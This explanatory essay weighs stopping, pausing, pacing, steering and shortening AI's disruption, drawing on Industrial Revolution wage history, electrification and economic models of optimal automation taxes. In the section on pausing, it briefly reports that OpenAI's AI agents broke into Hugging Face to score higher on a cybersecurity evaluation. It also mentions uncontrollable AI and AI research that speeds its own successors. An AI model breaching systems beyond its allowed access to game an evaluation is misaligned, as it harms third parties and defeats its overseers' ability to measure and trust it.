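# Steering or stopping AI: can the disruptive phase be shortened rather than prevented?

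## What would it mean to stop, steer or shorten the disruption from AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, or better. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working towards it. Many of the people involved expect its arrival to bring a difficult period of job losses, political strain and a higher chance of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that its makers can no longer control. Some people want to prevent that period by halting the technology. Others think the technology will come, or should, and that the practical task is to make the difficult period shorter and milder. The *disruptive phase* is the time from a technology's first large effects until society has adapted to it, and the second group's position depends on whether anyone can shorten it.

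### Five strategies

*Stopping* means halting the development of advanced AI, through a ban or moratorium, for decades or indefinitely. The best-known call of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every intellectual field) until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it.

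*Pausing* is a temporary halt with an end date or a condition for resuming. The line between pausing and stopping is blurred, since the open letter also names conditions, but those have no agreed test and might take decades to meet. A clearer case of pausing came in July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* had earlier proposed that whenever a model fails a set of safety evaluations, its developer should pause certain research and notify the other developers.

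*Pacing* limits how fast AI capabilities advance without halting them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), describes one approach suggested by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Companies would adopt common capability limits, and each would commit not to cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. They could keep training models below that limit in the meantime.

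*Steering* changes which technologies arrive first, in what form and under what rules, while development continues. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha takes an example from the proposals of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants stricter review of frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and faster review of the science that AI makes possible, such as new drugs. A government that did both would slow frontier models while speeding up that science.

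*Shortening* means reducing the length of the disruptive phase, or the total harm done in it, without preventing the technology. Unlike the other four terms, it refers to a result, which people can pursue in several ways, including wage insurance. Wage insurance pays workers who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference, which softens the loss and may get them into new work sooner. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic has proposed wage insurance together with capital accounts, tax incentives and a wider safety net.

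The strategies can be combined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks developers to steer and to slow down. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman has defended pacing as a way to soften the disruption, saying it may be needed to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels".

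### Two disruptions

The disruptive phase can bring two kinds of problem. *Social disruption* is job loss, falling wages, inequality and political strain while people and institutions adapt. The *dangerous period* is the time when a technology carries a raised risk of catastrophe. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* sorts the risks of AI under five headings, most of which fit one of these two categories. AI systems with hostile aims, terrorists who use AI for mass destruction and rulers who use it to seize power belong to the dangerous period. Mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth belong to social disruption. The fifth heading, indirect effects, includes both reckless changes to human biology and a widespread loss of purpose.

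The social disruption and the dangerous period need not start or finish together. Amodei thinks AI more capable than any human could be one or two years away, but that disrupting half of entry-level white-collar jobs would take one to five years because many businesses adopt new tools slowly. The social disruption ends when people have found new work or other sources of income, while the dangerous period ends when safeguards are good enough or the catastrophe has happened.

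For this reason, a measure that shortens one may lengthen the other. If governments slow AI down so that workers have time to retrain, fewer people lose their jobs in any one year. But Amodei believes that good defences against AI-run cyberattacks themselves require powerful AI. If he is right, slowing down makes the world wait longer for those defences while the first dangerous systems are already in use. If developers instead hurry to build the defences, the dangerous period may end sooner, but accountants, lawyers and programmers may all lose their work within the same few years. The two also worsen each other. Amodei warns that job losses could force governments to handle the security risks amid public anger and perhaps civil unrest, and that an overreaction to bioterrorism could end in a surveillance state.

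### Four meanings of shortening

Even for a single disruption, "shortening" is ambiguous. On a graph of harm per year over time, the line starts at zero, climbs as the technology spreads, peaks, and falls back as society adapts. Shortening the disruption could mean a later start, an earlier end, a lower peak, or less total harm, which is the area under the line.

An example with invented numbers can show how stopping, steering and shortening the disruption differ. If harm begins in 2027, rises steadily to a peak of 10 units a year and falls steadily to zero in 2039, its graph is a triangle. The total harm is the triangle's area, which is half of 12 years times 10 units a year, or 60 units.

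| Change to the curve | Begins | Ends | Peak (units a year) | Total harm (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2027 | 2039 | 10 | 60 |
| Later start | 2032 | 2044 | 10 | 60 |
| Earlier end | 2027 | 2035 | 10 | 40 |
| Lower peak, same length | 2027 | 2039 | 5 | 30 |
| Lower peak, much longer | 2027 | 2057 | 5 | 75 |

A later start moves the triangle to the right without changing its shape. It reduces harm only if people use the wait to change what follows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dismisses the 2023 calls for a slowdown because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He thinks researchers can learn from today's models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the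 risk.

Lowering the peak can increase total harm if the same measure stretches the disruption from, say, 12 years to 30. That may still be worthwhile, because employment offices and public budgets that can cope with a million displaced workers a year for ten years may fail if all ten million arrive at once. In that case, a tall peak does more damage than the area under the curve suggests. Total harm can also fall while the start, end and peak stay the same, if disruption drops steeply after the peak and stays low until the end.

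For the dangerous period, the height of the line is the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The area under the line determines the chance of getting through the period without one. A large enough catastrophe would leave no one alive to recover, whereas wages can recover after a bad decade.

Strictly, AI's disruption is shortened only if it ends earlier or is smaller in total. A later start or a lower peak counts only if it leads to one of those results.

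### The claim that society must pass through it

In Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, a mathematician predicts that nothing can prevent the fall of a galactic empire, but that the right preparations can shorten the dark age that follows from 30,000 years to 1,000. Two prominent figures in the technology industry have described AI in a broadly similar way.

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, the experimental arm of Google's parent company, once thought that people could still change the course of events. In an August 2025 podcast interview, he instead forecast a "short-term dystopia" lasting "12 to 15 years", with a clear slide into it from 2027 (The Singju Post, 2025). He expected people using AI to deprive others of freedom, work and any firm sense of what is real. The dystopia would end when humanity handed control to AI, and abundance would follow because machines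 would make almost everything at almost no cost.

Gawdat gives arguments for parts of this. He says no company can leave the AI race, because once one developer lets AI design the next AI, every rival has to copy it. He also says that his own start-up, which would once have needed 350 developers, runs on a very small team and a lot of AI. When the interviewer, Steven Bartlett, objected that demand for human contact would create new work, Gawdat replied that the customers for such services rely on salaries, which many of them will have lost.

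Gawdat gives much less support for his dates. Asked why the slide should begin in 2027, he talked about military spending and the profits that lenders make from war. That might explain why the times are bad, but not why they should last 12 years rather than five or forty. He expects a happy ending because he thinks human stupidity is a greater threat than machine intelligence, so AI in full control would be "our salvation". This assumes that such an AI would be benevolent, which people worried about the dangerous period doubt. His forecasts have since become bolder. According to the notes to a June 2026 episode of the same podcast, The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026), he says that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, has already arrived and that 30% of jobs will disappear by 2027.

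Gawdat also says that changing course is "completely within our hands", which seems to contradict his claim that there is "no escaping". The statements are consistent if he means that people could avoid the dystopia but won't, because too few of them are paying attention. On that reading, he is predicting what people will choose, and he would be wrong if they chose differently. The recovery he predicts is also uncertain by his own account. He describes a future in which the owners of the machines pay everyone else a basic income, then keep reducing it until they pay nothing, and in that future the disruption would never end.

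The title of Amodei's essay comes from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence". He calls the present a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". The essay centres on powerful AI, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He expects it within a few years because AI systems have improved predictably over a decade as developers added computing power and training tasks, and because AI already writes much of the code for the next generation of AI.

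Amodei defends the word "inevitable". He argues that the recipe for the technology is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. With so much money and military power at stake, and no meaningful way to enforce a halt, nobody could persuade those states to stop. His claim about enforcement fits poorly with the rest of the essay, where he calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI and wants to slow China by withholding them. If withholding them can slow one large country, it might also help to enforce a wider halt, provided that the countries controlling them agreed to one.

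Amodei has changed his position on speed. In January he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable" and hoped at most for a slight moderation. By September he wrote that the industry must slow down, citing the acceleration of AI research since the summer and the Hugging Face attack. He still treats the arrival of powerful AI as settled. Karpf (2026) rejects that too in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that new technologies develop where the money is and that regulation can change where that is.

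Amodei's January essay argues much more fully that the disruption will be hard than that it will end safely. Amodei does argue against the view that training inevitably makes AI seek power, because real models have a jumble of humanlike traits and no single ruling goal. He also gives detailed reasons to expect an unusually painful economic shock. AI is advancing faster than earlier technologies did, and it covers so many mental skills at once that displaced workers will have few similar jobs to move to. But he describes his remedies, including progressive taxation and reassigning staff within companies, as "ways to buy time", and hopes that AI will later help to restructure markets so that they work for everyone. Earlier shocks did pass, though some took decades, as with the long stagnation of British wages known as Engels' pause. For civilisation as a whole, he relies on humanity's habit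 of finding strength "seemingly at the last minute". One response on the forum LessWrong, *On the Adolescence of Technology*, likens this to trusting in the luck of Inspector Clouseau. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the good outcome more than he argues for it, and the complaint has force against the January essay too.

Gawdat and Amodei also disagree about what would end the disruptive phase, and this matters more than their difference in tone. If Gawdat is right that human control is the source of the harm, faster AI would bring relief sooner. But Amodei thinks AI that humans cannot control is among the main dangers, and if so, handing control to AI too early could keep humanity from getting through this period safely.

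### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

The early part of the disruption may be speeding up through *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model writes code and runs experiments for its successor, the successor is a better researcher, and the next round goes faster, as long as there is enough computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the full form, in which a system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Anthropic said it had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable.

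AI already does part of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, and in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. In November METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. That is a large change, but far smaller than the growth in code would suggest. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most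 informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

People building AI have begun to ask for a slower pace. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, one of several proposals that year for pacing AI development. Karpf welcomes regulation but objects to letting Amodei set its terms, because Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

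Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Four years before that essay, AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code. By the time he wrote it, they were writing most of the code at the leading AI developers. If the next four years bring as much change, a law that takes five years to pass will come too late to delay the disruption or lower its peak, and could affect only its final phase.

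## How long did earlier technological disruptions last, and what ended them?

Britain's Industrial Revolution began in the 1760s and 1770s, when inventors built machines to spin cotton and James Watt improved the steam engine. Economists often compare it with AI because most workers gained little from it for decades, though it made later generations far richer. Economists still disagree about how long that period of small gains lasted and what caused it.

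### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published an account of the misery of English factory workers. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' pause* (2009), which reported that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. But between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

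| Period | Growth of output per worker (% a year) | Growth of real wages (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 | 0.86 |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 | 1.61 |

The length of the pause depends on what counts as its end. On these figures, real wages stagnated for about 30 years from 1800 and were rising again by the 1840s. But labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to about half and did not recover until around 1900, so by that measure the disruption lasted about a century.

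Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital, meaning machines, mills, houses and roads. The new techniques let each worker produce more, but only with more equipment and, in the growing towns, more housing. Hiring more people did little to make up for the missing capital. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour and capital can replace each other. At a value of 1, a shortage of capital leaves the split between wages and profits unchanged. Allen estimated a value of about 0.2 for 1810, so the shortage shifted income towards the owners of capital. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th.

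Those profits eventually paid for the missing capital. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so landlords and capitalists did all the saving. Allen estimated that landlords saved about 14% of their rents and capitalists about 20% of their profits:

investment rate = 0.138 × (rents' share of income) + 0.196 × (profits' share of income)

The country invests about 7% of its income when rents and profits are each a fifth of national income, and about 9% when rents are a tenth and profits are two fifths. Because this increase is modest, capital took decades to catch up. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as the workforce multiplied by its productivity, and from then on wages rose with output.

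Allen built these steps into a mathematical model of the economy. He fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, yet it reproduced the timing of the turn between those years. When he reran it without population growth, the pause almost vanished, because there were no additional workers to equip. But population growth alone can't have caused the pause, because it was just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly.

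### The handloom weavers

National averages don't show the worst losses. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, demand for weavers soared. Allen (2017) estimates in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that weavers who worked at home on handlooms earned nearly double their expected pay from 1793 to 1817. Their high pay then helped to destroy the trade. William Horrocks's power loom of 1802 passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver, but it could compete because weavers had become so expensive. Allen calculates that if weavers' pay had followed the pattern of the 1770s, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, a speed engineers reached only around 1820.

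*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reports that a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. Around 1800 a week's income bought 281 pounds of food on average, and by about 1820 it bought 103.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth made on power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
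| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Most of the collapse in hand weavers' pay came before power looms had taken much of their work, although Acemoglu and Johnson blame the looms for it. In 1820 power looms made only a tenth of the cloth, and the number of hand weavers was at its peak. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so people kept joining the trade while its pay was falling. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall, and the machines then prevented pay from recovering.

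Few weavers could leave the trade. Lancashire, where many of them lived, had no other booming industry, and in 1820 the cotton factories employed only 126,000 people. Factory owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline after years of setting their own hours. The disruption lasted the entire working life of someone who took up weaving at 20 in 1806. That person would have been 64 in 1850, when 43,000 hand weavers remained.

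### What ended the pause, and could it have ended sooner?

Allen writes that wages could not have kept pace with productivity, because property owners would not save enough until their incomes rose. If he is right, a successful campaign for higher wages in 1810 would have slowed investment and prolonged the pause in wage growth. But Allen's model leaves out government. A state that borrowed less for war would have left more savings for industry, and one that taxed profits and spent the money on housing and sewers could have supplied some of the missing capital.

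Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the recovery to new kinds of work. Automation takes tasks away from people, and in their view wages recover reliably only when technology also creates tasks that need people. The railways and heavy industry created many such tasks, for example in design, repair and clerical work. These tasks were scarce before the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. In his study of the weavers, Allen describes this as an alternative explanation for the stagnation, one that includes a self-correcting process in which falling wages make it more profitable to invent new uses for labour.

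On this account, the pause could have been shorter if inventors had aimed at creating work sooner. Acemoglu and Johnson insist that the direction of technology was a choice, but their own example shows how limited that choice could be. Steam locomotives proved commercially viable only in 1829 and 1830, and no policy adopted in 1806 could have produced a railway age within a few years.

Acemoglu and Johnson also think workers needed power to claim a share of the gains. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832. Unions were illegal until 1824, while factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire workers who had quit another mill. Parliament could have changed these rules at any time, so this explanation leaves the most room for policy.

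The dates weaken the case that workers' bargaining power ended the disruption. Real wages were rising by the 1840s, but most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and unions gained secure legal standing only in 1871. Bargaining power better explains the years after 1860, when wages grew faster than output. The earlier Factory Acts barred children under nine from most textile mills in 1833 and limited women and teenagers there to ten hours a day in 1847. Such laws reduced the harm done in each year of the disruption, a benefit that doesn't appear in wage data.

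### Was there a pause at all?

Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, reworked Allen's comparison with newer national accounts in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020). Using Allen's own method, he found that output per worker rose by 39% between 1780 and 1840, rather than 46%. His larger objection is that workers and employers judge wages against different prices. Poor families spent much of their pay on food, while employers compared their wage bill with the price of their products. The price of British manufactures, especially cotton cloth, was falling fast, so a weekly wage could buy hardly any more bread and still take a steady share of what employers earned.

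From 1770 to 1840, British output per worker rose by 44%. Wages rose by 40% measured against the price of British output, but by only 27% measured against the cost of living. Labour's share of national income was 61% in 1770 and 59% in 1840, where Allen had found a fall from about 57% to 49%. Profits took a larger share, but Crafts found that the increase came from landlords.

These results weaken Allen's explanation of the pause more than the evidence that it happened. If labour's share hardly fell, there was no shift of income from workers to capitalists for a shortage of capital to explain. But Crafts's figures still show the purchasing power of wages rising by only 14% in the 60 years to 1830. He attributes this to slow productivity growth, which averaged less than 0.4% a year, and to a population growing three times as fast as before 1770. He estimates that the same population growth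 in earlier times would have cut real wages by about 25%. Steam did little for productivity at first, and its greatest effect came in the third quarter of the 19th century, nearly 100 years after Watt's patent.

Crafts cites two other wage series in which real wages grew more, by 35% and 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but he sees no good reason to prefer them. The economist Gregory Clark compiled the one with the larger rise. Allen had already argued that some of Clark's changes made the price index worse, and that even Clark's index shows a pause, though a milder one.

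The Economist, in *The jobs apocalypse* (2026), relies on Crafts to argue that the pause is a poor guide to what AI will do. The number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, and wages grew no more slowly during the pause than in the half-century before it. The magazine blames politicians for the hardship, because war and tariffs on imported grain made food expensive. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster adoption of technology, adds war debt and bad harvests to the causes. Its *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) gives the same figures for productivity growth as Crafts, so it adds little independent support. ITIF also urges readers to distrust the idea of the pause because of Engels's politics, which have no bearing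 on the wage data.

Economists at MIT's Stone Center take the other side. Their summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), describes real wages as largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s. The Economist accepts that wages "barely budged" between 1790 and 1840. Both sides broadly agree that living standards stagnated, but they disagree about whether employers kept the gains or the gains were small.

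That affects whether anyone could have shortened the pause. If expensive food was the main problem, Parliament prolonged the hardship by keeping the Corn Laws, its tariffs on grain, until 1846. Allen had already answered such arguments by pointing out that his model produces a pause without any wars or tariffs. But he fitted the model to a fall in labour's share of income that Crafts's data do not show. The evidence now favours slow productivity growth, a rising population and expensive food as explanations over a large transfer of income from workers to capitalists. Mechanisation still hurt the weavers, and Crafts himself calls its effect on some workers "devastating".

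### Why electricity took forty years to pay off

Electricity was slow to make businesses more efficient. Power stations were running in New York and London by the early 1880s, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity had improved business efficiency. The economic historian Paul David pointed to this delay in 1990, when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. In *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899.

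The gains came abruptly in the 1920s. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts the rate at more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause. Over the same decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

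The delay came mostly from factory layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to machines on several floors. Manufacturers first added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. That saved some fuel but didn't change the building or the flow of work. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then put the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and build lighter walls because the walls no longer had to hold up heavy shafts. They could also alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine likewise concluded in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that energy savings mattered less than the additional output from the same workers and equipment.

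To get those gains, a manufacturer needed a new factory, and the old one usually still worked. Scrapping it early was unprofitable, so many owners waited until the investment boom of the 1920s. Power was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917. After that, large regional utilities, regulated by states and largely free of town governments' control, brought prices down. This change in regulation sped up adoption. Making it earlier might have brought cheap power sooner, but factory owners would still have been reluctant to abandon serviceable buildings.

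American wages did not stall during this surge as Britain's had. War and then new laws cut off mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think scarce labour and electrification reinforced each other, because employers with fast, tightly linked production lines wanted experienced workers who would stay. So wages can rise during a productivity surge, at least when labour is scarce.

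### Perez's theory of phases

David's *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of the argument, describes whole economic regimes forming around a "general purpose engine" such as the dynamo or the computer. The economist Carlota Perez turned a similar idea into a theory of timing in her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*. She identifies five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century.

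In the *installation* period, which lasts 20 or 30 years, investors pour money into the new technology. Old industries decline, inequality grows, and speculation builds into a bubble. When the bubble bursts, the *turning point* begins, and governments and businesses rewrite the rules of finance, work and welfare to suit the new technology. In the *deployment* period, the technology spreads through the rest of the economy and more people share in the gains. Perez gives no fixed length for the turning point. In her cases it has lasted from a few years to more than a decade, depending largely on politics. If she is right, the turning point is when governments could do most to shorten the disruption.

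Critics object that Perez fitted the periods to history after the fact, and the two cases above support this objection. She dates the first deployment period from 1798 to 1829, almost exactly the years in which Allen found no growth in real wages. Her age of steel and electricity ends around 1918, just before American factories made their greatest gains from electric power. Perez can reply that those gains belong to the next revolution, based on oil and mass production, but if she can move the boundaries this way, her theory is hard to disprove. She first placed the turning point for computers after the dot-com crash of 2000, and later treated the crash of 2008 as part of the same episode. Her phases are a useful guide to what might happen after a bubble, but not to how long AI's disruption will last.

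### Which causes of delay were open to choice?

Governments could have removed some causes of delay within a few years. Parliament had passed the Corn Laws and the ban on unions, and American legislators decided who regulated electricity. Other causes would have taken longer to remove under any policy. Engineers needed decades to make steam engines efficient, and a country can build only so many houses and mills in a year. No law could have kept handloom weavers competitive for long, but poor relief or help with moving and retraining could have made their decline less brutal. Today's governments have far more of these tools than Britain had in 1840, as the economics blog Conversable Economist points out.

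AI could spread faster than steam or electricity because a business can start using new software without replacing its building. That removes one cause of the delay David described, but the other remains, because a firm that adds AI to its old routines may gain as little as a factory owner who bolted an electric motor to the old shafts. The Economist notes that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year for long, and suggests watching for growth above that rate as an early sign that AI is different. The change may also come in bursts, since almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during recessions.

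Faster diffusion could make the disruption shorter but harder for workers. If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of a trade's members retire each year, so the trade can shrink at that pace without layoffs. The number of handloom weavers fell by about 11% a year between 1835 and 1845. If AI eliminated half the jobs in an occupation within five years, retirement would remove only an eighth of the workforce, and the rest of the cuts would fall on people in mid-career. This is one reason economists have tried to model the best speed for automation.

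The speed at which AI learns new tasks also matters. British workers eventually found jobs on the railways and in offices because machines could not do that work. An AI that learns new tasks as quickly as businesses invent them would weaken this route to recovery, however many years people had to adjust. In 1821, when the economist David Ricardo was changing his mind about whether machinery helps workers, he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that people do, "there would be no demand for labor".

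## Would slower automation ease the disruption or prolong it?

Slower automation gives displaced workers more time to find other jobs. It also postpones the gains from the new technology, and it may keep people in trades that have no future. Whether the extra time outweighs these drawbacks depends mostly on how fast people can move into new work.

### A backlog of displaced workers

To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that a technology eliminates ten million jobs and that one million displaced people can find new work each year. If the jobs disappear over five years, two million people lose their work each year and only one million find more. The number out of work grows by a million a year, peaks at five million in year five and falls to zero in year ten. In total, people spend 25 million person-years out of work (half of five million people times ten years).

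| Jobs disappear over | People re-employed per year | Peak backlog | Last worker re-employed | Total time out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 million | 5 million | year 10 | 25 million person-years |
| 10 years | 1 million | none | year 10 | none |
| 5 years | 1.5 million | 2.5 million | year 6.7 | 8.3 million person-years |

If the same jobs disappear over ten years, people find new work as fast as they lose the old, so no backlog forms, but the last of them still changes jobs in year ten. Faster re-employment both reduces the harm and shortens it, while slower displacement only reduces it. Spreading the losses over 20 years instead of ten would double the length of the transition without preventing any more unemployment.

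### Why firms may automate too fast

Without government intervention, firms decide how fast to automate by comparing the cost with the profits they expect. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) conclude in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast, even from the standpoint of a government that cares only about efficiency, not equality.

In the model, machines can take over some occupations but not others. As automation gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and wages fall in the occupations that machines can take over and rise in the rest. Displaced workers can't switch occupations at once. Chances to move come at random, many movers go through unemployment or retraining, and some of their old skills are useless in the new job. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but nobody will lend to them.

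A firm deciding how fast to automate discounts its future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the choices of people who have savings. A displaced worker without savings values a dollar this year far more than a dollar in ten years. If firms automated more slowly at first, the economy would give up some later output, but displaced workers would earn more in the years when they are poorest. No single firm gains by considering this benefit to workers, so a government can improve on the market by temporarily taxing automation.

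To measure the gain, Beraja and Zorzi fitted an expanded model to the United States from 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. In the model, a tenth of workers change occupation each year, and each move permanently lowers a worker's productivity by 18%. Unemployment benefits replace 40% of pay. Without intervention, wages in automated occupations eventually fall 36% below wages elsewhere. By 2020, 39% of workers in the model have routine jobs. The actual share, which Beraja and Zorzi did not use to fit the model, was about 41%.

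In this model, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level if the government does nothing, and 22 years under the best policy. The tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% or 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. Workers who start in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%, because firms pay smaller dividends.

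The overall gain from slowing automation is 0.20% in the version of Beraja and Zorzi's paper published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. An early version, Beraja and Zorzi (2022), put it at about 4%, or 6% for a government that also values equality, and people still quote the 4%. Slowing automation closes more than half of the welfare gap between displaced workers and others, but it makes little difference to the economy as a whole. The gain stays between 0.19% and 0.29% when the assumptions change, as long as wages diverge at the speed seen in the data. It grew when Beraja and Zorzi let wages diverge faster, which matters for AI.

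Governments could pay the workers instead. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the tax would take about $19,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times what the United States spends, on the same basis, on Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for people who lose jobs to imports.

Many tax systems subsidise automation, so a government may be able to slow it without a new tax. In a collection of policy ideas from Anthropic, Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center points out that American firms can deduct the full cost of an AI system at once but face many restrictions when they deduct the cost of training staff. Beraja and Zorzi suggest lowering such subsidies temporarily, as South Korea did with its tax credits for automation.

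### Why the tax should fade

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, reach a similar policy from a concern for fairness. In their model, workers in disrupted jobs move to other work at a steady rate, and until they do, each dollar is worth more to them than to everyone else. A tax on the new technology keeps their wages higher in the meantime. For the workers still in the disrupted jobs, the formula for the best tax is:

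tax rate = (their total wages ÷ spending on the technology) × (extra value of a dollar to them) × (percentage fall in their wages when use of the technology rises by 1%)

The full formula adds a similar term for all other workers. As an invented example, suppose the disrupted workers earn $200 billion and firms spend $100 billion on the technology. A dollar is worth 20% more to these workers than to the average person, and 1% more use of the technology cuts their wages by 0.2%. The tax is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 8%. It falls to 4% once half of the workers have left for other jobs, and falls further as firms spend more on the technology. A permanent tax would keep reducing output long after the workers it was meant to protect had changed jobs or retired.

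A lasting tax could also persuade people to stay in declining jobs. In the ten-year version of the backlog example, if slower displacement made people 20% slower to move, the economy would re-employ only 800,000 a year. The backlog would peak at two million and clear after 12.5 years, for a total of 12.5 million person-years. Slower automation would then prolong the disruption, though it would still halve the harm. Lehr and Restrepo find that when workers respond to incentives in this way, the tax should still start high but fade faster. In some cases, a subsidy for the technology should eventually replace the tax.

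They applied the formula to two American disruptions, the automation of routine jobs and the growth of imports from China.

| | Routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Affected workers who move to other work each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Their welfare loss without a tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best tax in the first decade | 7.5–10% | 5–10% |
| Year the tax reaches 1%, at the earliest | 2020 | 2005 |
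| Their position with the tax | no loss, or a gain of up to 1% | a loss of less than 9% |

People moved out of these jobs very slowly, which is why the best taxes last so long. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply within two years of 1990. That speed would have been justified only if workers left the exposed industries at about 20% a year, but they appear to have left at about 3%. If workers can save, the best policy is to delay all automation for four or five years so that they can prepare, which is equivalent to announcing a technology and promising to deploy it later.

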